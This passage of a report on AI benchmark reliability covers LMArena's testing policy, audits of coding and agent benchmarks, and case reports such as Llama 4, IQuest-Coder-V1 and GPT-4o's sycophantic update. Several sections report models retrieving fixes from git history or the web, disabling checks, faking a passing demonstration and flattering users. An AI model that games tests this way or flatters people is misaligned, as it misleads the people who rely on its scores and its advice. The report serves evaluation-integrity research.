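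The "preliminary" label that LMArena introduced on September 18, 2025 covers more cases. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that was tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" score until it has received enough votes after release. The table compares the audit's five recommendations with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
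|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
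| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena adopted the last recommendation and has partly dealt with uneven sampling. It now weights votes so that a model's rating doesn't depend on how often the site shows it, but developers whose models appear more often still collect more prompts. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the October version doesn't mention this.

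When a model enters the leaderboard shortly before its public release, Arena now also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

The rules on private variants have changed least. Under the current policy, Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. If a developer picks the best of 27 identical variants at that point, the winner's score will be about 22 points too high on average. Arena warns readers about this with a "preliminary" label, but its policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, another 1,000 votes would only halve the error, to about 11 points.

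Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to disclose how many candidate models they tested and to provide a record showing that they finalized the list before seeing any results. Arena's policy does not require developers to do either.

Arena has become a large business. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). By June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). The company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*,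 2026).

Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but some of the developers it ranks are now potential or actual customers. None of these reports suggests that paying for evaluations improves a model's rating. A strict limit on private testing could, however, annoy the companies Arena wants to sell to, so it has a commercial reason not to impose one. Outsiders can check part of Arena's work because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, but to count the private tests they would probably still have to ask the anonymous models to identify themselves.

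## Audits of coding and agent benchmarks

Scores on coding benchmarks depend less on taste than users' votes do, because a program runs the model's code and checks the result. But people still write the tests, describe the tasks and decide what the model can access while it works, and auditors have found serious faults in all three.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem is based on a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the grader runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The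 other passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change didn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and some of the tests reject any other fix. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests, with help from professional developers. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on testing coding agents, gives the number of developers as 93. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in the tables of scores published when models launch.

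By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

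In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

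The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only those would score 83.6%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes, because o3 would mostly have passed those problems.

Tests that reject correct work lower scores, but they also favour a model that has memorised the original fix, including the names the tests require. Suppose Heron and a rival are equally good at programming and would both fail all 82 faulty problems without memorisation, but Heron has memorised enough to pass half of them. Heron would lead by 8.2 points, more than the best score had risen in six months.

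### Models that had seen the fixes

OpenAI first suspected its own models because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a particular new parameter that the problem description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for such memories more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's ID, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each answer or supply the first words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much specific new information each answer contained. In the strongest cases a second judge checked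 that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

All three models could reproduce details of some problems. Given part of a bug report about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 wrote the new lines of the fix, including a password check that the hint hadn't mentioned. Gemini produced both the description and the corrected code of another problem from its ID alone. The example from Opus is weaker evidence. Opus quoted a code comment and the lines below it word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. They were in earlier public copies of Astropy, the astronomy software concerned, and GPT-5's question had already revealed the behavior that the fix stopped.

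The probing shows that the models had seen some of the fixes. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it didn't report how much better they do or how many problems each model remembered.

A company can train its model on these fixes without deciding to cheat. Once a project accepts a fix, later copies of its code usually contain it. Training on public code is a sensible way to teach a model programming, but a company that does so will take in Django's fixes with the rest of Django. Deleting copies of the benchmark from the training data won't remove them. The company would have to leave out these projects altogether or keep only versions older than the bug reports, and it would also have to leave out any release notes and discussions that describe the fixes.

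Companies choose whether to advertise their SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI stopped reporting its own in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's criticism is more credible because it created the benchmark. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each problem, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the faulty problems.

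### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 problems, of which 731 are public. Scale took some of the others from startups' private code. OpenAI had also tested models for memorization of this benchmark, and it found fewer and milder signs. No model could reproduce a complete fix.

The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, after the best score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. Engineers separately reviewed the same 286, with five assigned to each problem, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the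 benchmark is broken, which is between the two results (27% and 34%). In one broken problem, the instructions specify a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 problems. By the lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The same count found about 30 problems that are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 others whose tests or instructions should make even a good programmer fail. It may have guessed well, had the fixes in its training data, or looked them up during the test.

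### Answers in the harness

Faulty tests and remembered fixes can mislead readers without anyone intending it, but a harness that contains the answers is harder to excuse. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found one with Meerkat, their system for auditing traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did). Meerkat groups similar traces, and an AI agent then searches the groups for evidence that someone broke a rule stated in plain language. The researchers checked its findings on real benchmarks by hand.

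The main case was ForgeCode, a harness that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026 with a pass rate of 81.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. Meerkat examined 364 of ForgeCode's traces and found that the harness gave the model instruction files, which on two tasks clearly contained the correct answer. According to one file, an earlier run had failed because it wrote down the wrong name, and the file included the right one. The agent copied that name and then checked it against the same file.

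The researchers replaced every result whose trace mentioned such a file with a result from the next-best entry that used the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put it in 14th place. This estimate is less certain than the finding. Two tasks account for at most 2.2 points of the ten-point drop, and the rest comes from tasks where the trace mentions a file but doesn't clearly show an answer in it. The researchers could see only the parts of the files that appeared in the traces.

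Their wider audit found that the harnesses of the top three Terminal-Bench 2 entries supplied answers to the model, and that at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks contained violations. Developers were not responsible for all of these violations, so 28 is not a count of dishonest teams. Terminal-Bench has since tightened its submission rules.

Stein and colleagues call the ForgeCode case developer cheating. An automatic process that learns from earlier results could also have written the note about the failed run, but the developer would still have been responsible for submitting a harness that contained the answers. Developer cheating differs from a shortcut that a model finds itself. On BountyBench, a security benchmark, an agent lacked the software it needed to attack a program, so it built a fake demonstration that passed grading, without being told to do this or given an answer.

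False passes sometimes occur when neither the developer nor the model has done anything wrong. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken installation left the grader without the correct result to compare against, and it accepted wrong answers. After a repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. All these faults can produce the same false pass, and identifying the one responsible requires checking the traces and the benchmark's code.

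*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a system that looks for such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In the paper's first example, which builds on a problem reported with the model IQuest-Coder-V1, the grader accepts test results from an environment that the model's own code can alter. Other benchmarks leave the answers where the model can find them, or check a side effect instead of the work itself. BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. These scores don't show how often real entries exploit the weaknesses.

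### Time limits, repairs and rankings

A developer can also gain many points through settings that readers never see. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after repairing the benchmark. For the repair, AI agents gathered user complaints and studied traces, an automatic check reran the reference solutions, and the benchmark's maintainers decided what to change.

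They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, although people had reviewed the benchmark extensively before its release. In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve depended on software packages, web pages or other outside material that had since changed, and eight gave the agent or the reference solution too few resources. Some tasks had several defects. The repairs made a large difference to individual tasks. One asks for a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, and its average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

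The researchers then ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but no combination moved more than three places in the ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The defects therefore hardly affected the comparison between strong and weak agents. They matter more when comparing close rivals, as launch tables mostly do.

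The choice of harness affected scores more than the repairs did. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was about 30 points; the ICML 2026 version of *Benchmarks as Software* gives the largest gap as 29.9. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the usual time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to five points for GPT-5.4 mini. The models could do most of these tasks with either harness, but Terminus-2 was too slow for the usual time limit. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time.

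Such long limits break the benchmark's rules, and the researchers used them only as an experiment. But a company with a slow harness could gain 20 points or more by quietly extending the limit, and readers couldn't tell from the published score. Even at the official limit, comparing one company's model in a fast harness with a rival's in a slow one partly measures speed.

Repairing a benchmark involves similar choices. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, released a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before Buchanan and colleagues released theirs. By its account, changes to the software environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When a test checked for something the instructions hadn't mentioned, Z.ai usually added the requirement to the instructions, which can give away part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to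 accept any correct answer. Z.ai also told the agent in five tasks that it can't view images, which is true of only some models.

### Looking up the answer during the test

Runtime contamination means that a model can access the answers during a test. Published estimates of how often models use those answers vary widely.

| Audit | Benchmark | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | at least 0.3% | all attempts |
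| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | at least 0.1% | all attempts |
| Stein and colleagues | Cybench | 3.4% | successful attempts |
| Kouremetis | Cybench (23 tasks) | 37.1% | successful attempts |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | 63% | successful attempts by one model |

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports the lowest rates of cheating. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and searched the records of its past tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, some models had found solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, some had looked at newer versions of the software. In another 0.2% of attempts on that benchmark, a model passed by disabling checks, which is gaming the grader rather than looking up an answer.

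In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks for the security company Dreadnode. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. This means 37.1% of all passes showed some sign of cheating.

Part of the gap between Dreadnode's rate and CAISI's comes from how each is calculated. As a share of all attempts, which is how CAISI counts, Dreadnode's rate is 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's. But Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool, and its basic instructions didn't forbid them to look for solutions. When it listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Dreadnode also counted any pass with signs of cheating, while CAISI counted only passes that succeeded because of cheating. The models Dreadnode tested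 were mostly newer, and CAISI describes its own figures as lower bounds.

Jain reports the highest rate in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. An AI auditor read 731 traces of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful traces, the model had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the record of later changes stored with the project's code.

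Opus could evidently solve most of the problems whose fixes it had retrieved, so much less than 63% of its score was false. It scored 87.1%, which means it had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all problems. When Cursor removed the later history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%. Even the 14.1 points may be slightly too high, because the restrictions also cut the model off from ordinary documentation. Dreadnode's 26.1% probably understates what its models could do honestly, because it counts every pass with signs of cheating as a failure, even if the model could have solved the problem without cheating.

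The inflation varied greatly between models, so no single adjustment can correct all the published scores. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points under the same restrictions, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain also found that models tried to retrieve answers more often when the instructions told them to work without stopping.

### Where SWE-bench Pro stands now

SWE-bench Pro remains in use, but in several versions. For *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) corrected 102 of the 731 public problems, or 14%. That is about half of OpenAI's estimate, but they started from only 119 suspected faults, whereas OpenAI's filter had flagged 286. They also blocked access to the stored history, leftover answer files and code-hosting websites. With access blocked but the problems not yet corrected, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fell from 78.8% to 57.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro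 only from 50.0% to 49.1%, which cut GLM's lead from 29 points to eight.

Scale AI has audited the original version too. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for passes in which a model had knowingly exploited a weakness. Among the problems that every model in a comparison had passed, the share with at least one such pass rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers don't attribute the recent falls to better behaviour, because the models hadn't all had the same access to the internet and the stored history.

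They also found that repairs can fail. In one problem, they blocked the model's access to the hidden material through the stored history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The repair seemed successful because the recorded exploit no longer worked, but the model found the copy in one of seven new attempts. Scale has released cleaned files as version 1.1, but the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that files in one official collection may still be unrepaired.

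A score on SWE-bench Pro therefore means little unless the developer also states the version, the harness and whether the model had internet access. In September 2026, according to the AI company Morph, the best score in Scale's standardised tests was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the top score, 89.9%, on a list of results mostly reported by the developers themselves. The models differ, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure inflation, but readers who take both as "SWE-bench Pro" scores could easily mistake it for a difference in ability.

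Some developers have moved to newer benchmarks. When the coding company Cognition released its own benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October, it reported the results alongside those from DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0's predecessor.

### What a developer is answerable for

A developer can't foresee every shortcut its model will take. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, considers the model's understanding of the rules irrelevant to a test's validity. If a model passes in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the score no longer measures what it should. The developer chose the environment, holds the traces and decides whether to publish, so it is responsible for the score even if nobody on its staff acted dishonestly.

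GLM-5.2's drop in the sealed test is especially awkward for Z.ai, which had reported that the model learned to read protected files during training. Z.ai added safeguards, but the drop suggests they weren't enough. After such a warning, a company has good reason to check its benchmark runs before publishing the scores.

These checks can be done in practice. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs without network access and with all later history removed. The developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to this kind of cheating. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it removed the leaked history, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and searched its own runs for cheating before reporting scores. Cursor no longer treats Composer 2.5's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score as reliable.

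Other companies add a footnote to their scores. In April 2026, OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score with a warning about memorisation, and when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its checks had flagged some benchmark problems. Ganhotra objects that the companies kept reporting the scores. A footnote is better than silence, but readers can't tell from it how many points to take off. A second score, from a sealed run or from only the unflagged problems, would show them.

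Companies can avoid public leaks by writing private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. But it disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them, so outsiders cannot check them for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in both versions of SWE-bench.

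## Case reports: releases whose scores misled

When a single release has a misleading score, outsiders can sometimes work out what the developer did and judge whether anyone meant to mislead. The strongest evidence of intent comes from a case that predates today's chatbots.

### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet was a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the answers for 100,000 test images on a server, and each team could submit at most two sets of guesses per week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. In June the organisers reported that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, although the limit allowed fewer than 50.

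The team apologised and called it a mistake. Baidu then investigated, said a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed the scientist in charge. The organisers barred the team for a year. The team almost certainly knew it was getting around the rule, because using 30 accounts by accident is hard.

Luck from the extra attempts would have added at most a few hundredths of a percentage point to Baidu's score, and Baidu led Google by 0.24 points. With 100,000 images, the standard error of such a score is about 0.07 points, so the best of 47 equally good programs would score about 0.15 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 200 about 0.18. The larger danger was that a team that sees 200 scores can keep adjusting its program to the test images. Nobody outside Baidu could tell how much of the lead came from such adjustments.

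### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, in April 2025. In a launch post that Willison quotes, Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, praised Maverick's performance for its cost. He cited an LMArena rating of 1417, enough for second place, for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the Maverick people could download.

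Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the Arena than elsewhere, even with the instructions Meta recommended. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

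The Decoder cautions that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may be less dramatic than it sounds. The reason for the fall is also not obvious. LMArena's "style control" adjustment tries to remove the influence of length and formatting on the votes, and with it the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. Either much of its appeal lay in something the adjustment doesn't measure, such as a friendly tone, or the two versions differed in more than style.

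Meta told the technology site The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta left out the fact that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena likewise said that Meta should have been clearer.

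Al-Dahle also faced a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. The rumour started with an anonymous post whose writer claimed to have resigned over the project. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that it spread quickly because so many people were already disappointed with the models. Al-Dahle replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up properly.

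Independent tests partly supported him. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had made Scout look worse than it was by rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout's score on its overall index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. The models' weakness with long texts was harder to explain away. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (word pieces), but in a test of understanding long stories, with 120,000 tokens of text, Scout scored 15.6%. Maverick scored 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

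Al-Dahle denied only that Meta had trained on test items. His denial is consistent with LMArena's findings and with Yann LeCun's remark to the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". If LeCun is right that the team used different models for different benchmarks, the practice went beyond the Arena, and Meta's launch table compared rivals with Llama 4 scores that came from more than one model.

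LeCun's remark is informed but probably second-hand. He was Meta's chief AI scientist but didn't lead the Llama 4 team, and according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions, fine-tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores. The best-documented example is still the Arena entry, which Meta had called experimental from the start.

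By LeCun's account, the launch left Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, very upset. He "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Many people left. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and he went on to run a new lab there. Fortune (2026) describes the person who denied the test-set rumour as a former Meta executive. LeCun's account of Zuckerberg's motives is hard to check, and a weak model would have been reason enough to reorganise even if its scores had not been misleading.

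There is strong evidence that Meta deliberately tuned a version for voters. Meta said so, and the audit of the Arena attributed 27 private variants to it in the weeks before the launch. The evidence that it meant to deceive is weaker, because the launch post mentioned the experimental version. The test-set rumour rests on one unverified, anonymous post.

### IQuest-Coder-V1 and the answers in the history

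In early 2026 the developer IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of programming models, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The previous best score was 80.9%, and IQuestLab's largest models had only 40 billion parameters.

IQuestLab had published the traces of its test run, and people on X went through them. The model had been using `git log`, a command that lists changes to a project. The list should have ended at the bug report, but in IQuestLab's setup it also included later changes, among them the correct fixes. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying these fixes.

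IQuestLab retested the model in the official environment and lowered its claimed score from 81.4% to 76.2%. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review, attributes the inflated score to outdated copies of the test software that left later changes readable. The original score meant 407 of the 500 problems were solved. If a quarter of those answers were copied, that is about 100 problems, but the new score of 381 is only 26 lower. Luck differs between runs, but the model could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied problems by itself. Cursor found the same pattern with Opus 4.8.

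Without the 26 problems, the model no longer beat the previous best score. IQuestLab's *IQuest Coder V1*, the project's description of the model, now gives the corrected figure but still calls it a leading result.

There is little evidence that IQuestLab meant to cheat. A commenter on Hacker News argued that a team that publishes its traces probably made an honest mistake, and that people new to benchmarking easily make this one. Publishing the traces would have been a strange choice for someone hiding copied answers. But IQuestLab could have avoided the mistake by using the official environment, which no longer had the fault, or by reading a sample of its traces before announcing a record. With this much copying, even 20 successful traces would almost certainly have included an example.

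### Soofi S and the test labelled "train"

Soofi S is a German and English model from a consortium of research institutes and companies, with funding from Germany's economics ministry. Its technical report appeared in July 2026. One of the most impressive results was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Soofi S got 43.4%, against 33.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The two models have the same architecture, so the team presented the comparison as a measure of its training data's quality, and credited the gain mainly to reasoning material in the later part of training.

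Then the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch found that the training mixture included lightly rephrased GPQA Diamond questions. The team confirmed this in a corrected report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), which explains how the questions got there.

The team had deliberately collected the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks, paraphrased them in English and German, and added them to the later training data under the name QA-base. It considered this normal and cited similar material in the training of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. But GPQA has only one set of questions, meant only for testing, and the file is labeled "train". The team's software chose files by label, so it collected the test questions. The same thing happened with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks.

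Nothing looked wrong during training. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the material prepared for that phase, and the GPQA score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. Scores on other benchmarks rose by comparable amounts. Droste and colleagues include the curve to show why they missed the problem. A smooth curve therefore doesn't prove that a developer's data was clean.

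The leak's contribution to the 9.6-point lead is uncertain. The score rose by 11.1 points in the phase that included the leaked questions, so they could account for the entire lead. But that phase also included a lot of legitimate science and reasoning material, which could have raised the score too. Luck could also have contributed, since 9.6 points is only 19 questions and each model's score has a standard error of more than three points. Repeating the later training without the leaked questions would be the clearest test, and would take roughly a quarter of the original computation, or more than 60,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

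The leak also affected the original report's average for "held-out" English benchmarks, which included GPQA. Soofi S beat Nemotron on that average by 41.4 to 34.7. The team called these benchmarks held-out because it hadn't used them in the experiments that shaped the model. Holding out a benchmark this way prevents developers from tuning the model to it, but its questions can still end up in the training data. GPQA probably accounts for only part of the lead. If it was one of five equally weighted benchmarks, for example, it contributed 1.9 of the 6.7 points.

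The team removed the GPQA scores, recalculated the other averages for every model in the comparison and withdrew the held-out results. It also published a cleaned version of QA-base and warned users about the three other benchmarks, because testing Soofi S on them may give inflated scores.

To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each dataset against a list of approved training files, which addresses the cause directly. It will also search its training data for word sequences from its tests. The second check is less promising because the leaked questions were paraphrases, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters miss most paraphrases.

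The evidence suggests that the leak was accidental. The team never reported scores on three of the four leaked benchmarks, so it had nothing to gain from including those three, and it described its training data in enough detail for an outsider to find the problem. However, the team deliberately trained the model on paraphrased benchmark questions, and the correction leaves most of that material in place. Soofi S may therefore still have an advantage on some benchmarks over models trained less on such questions.

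In September 2026, deutschland.de's *AI made in Germany* presented Soofi S as a way to reduce dependence on American providers. The Soofi consortium's page, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, invites companies to try the model but says it isn't yet generally available.

### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

In April 2025 OpenAI's own measurements misled the company about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's choices had raised its internal scores more than the usefulness they were supposed to measure. No published benchmark score was involved.

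OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of its users, and a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

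An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a problem. Suppose Heron has to comment on a user's weak business plan. The main grader gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Heron's maker tries out three new reward signals, each giving the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If it adds one of them with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.76 to 0.58, so a team that tested each signal separately would see no problem. If it adds all three with 20% each, the main grader's weight falls to 40% and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68.

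OpenAI tested the combined update, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and its published guidelines for its models discourage it, but none of its launch tests measured it.

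The company trusted good numbers over a few people's impressions, and it now says that was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted users' preferences and thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

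Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model. Its account of the decision to launch is credible, since a company gains little by inventing a story in which it overruled its own testers. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, because OpenAI says only that the thumbs-up data "likely" amplified the problem and doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Both OpenAI and Meta had optimised a model for users' approval that spring. Meta's version stayed on the Arena, so it misled people who read the ranking. OpenAI put its version into its product, where the effect on users was worse but became obvious within a weekend.

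### The cases that nobody finds

All these cases became known because somebody had access to the relevant records. ImageNet's organisers could count submissions on their own server. LMArena could test the Llama 4 that Meta had released and compare it with the experimental version. IQuestLab published its traces, the Soofi team documented its training data, and OpenAI described its own mistake. A company that keeps its model, data and test records secret could have done most of these things without anyone finding out.

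Known cases are therefore a poor guide to who games benchmarks most. Suppose 100 open and 100 secretive developers each release a model, and 20 scores in each group are badly inflated. If outsiders detect half of the inflated scores from open developers but only one in 20 from secretive ones, they will find ten cases among the open developers and one among the secretive. The open developers will look ten times worse, although both groups had the same number of inflated scores. Publicity may also discourage the openness that made the discoveries possible, since the Soofi team would have avoided an embarrassing correction by saying less about its data.

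Nobody has counted the releases that passed an equally close examination, so five incidents could be most of what happened in a decade or a tiny fraction of it. The known errors are also probably larger than usual, because a score only two points too high tends to go unnoticed.

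## Comparisons across many models: how large the distortion is

Researchers can also compare many models' scores on an old benchmark with their scores on new or private questions of the same kind. They can include any model that outsiders can run, even one from a secretive company, so the result depends less on which developers get caught.

### New questions for old tests

The best-known comparison concerns ImageNet, the photograph contest that barred Baidu. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original organisers' procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, which the team equated with losing about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, a similar test with smaller images, scores fell by 3 to 15 points.

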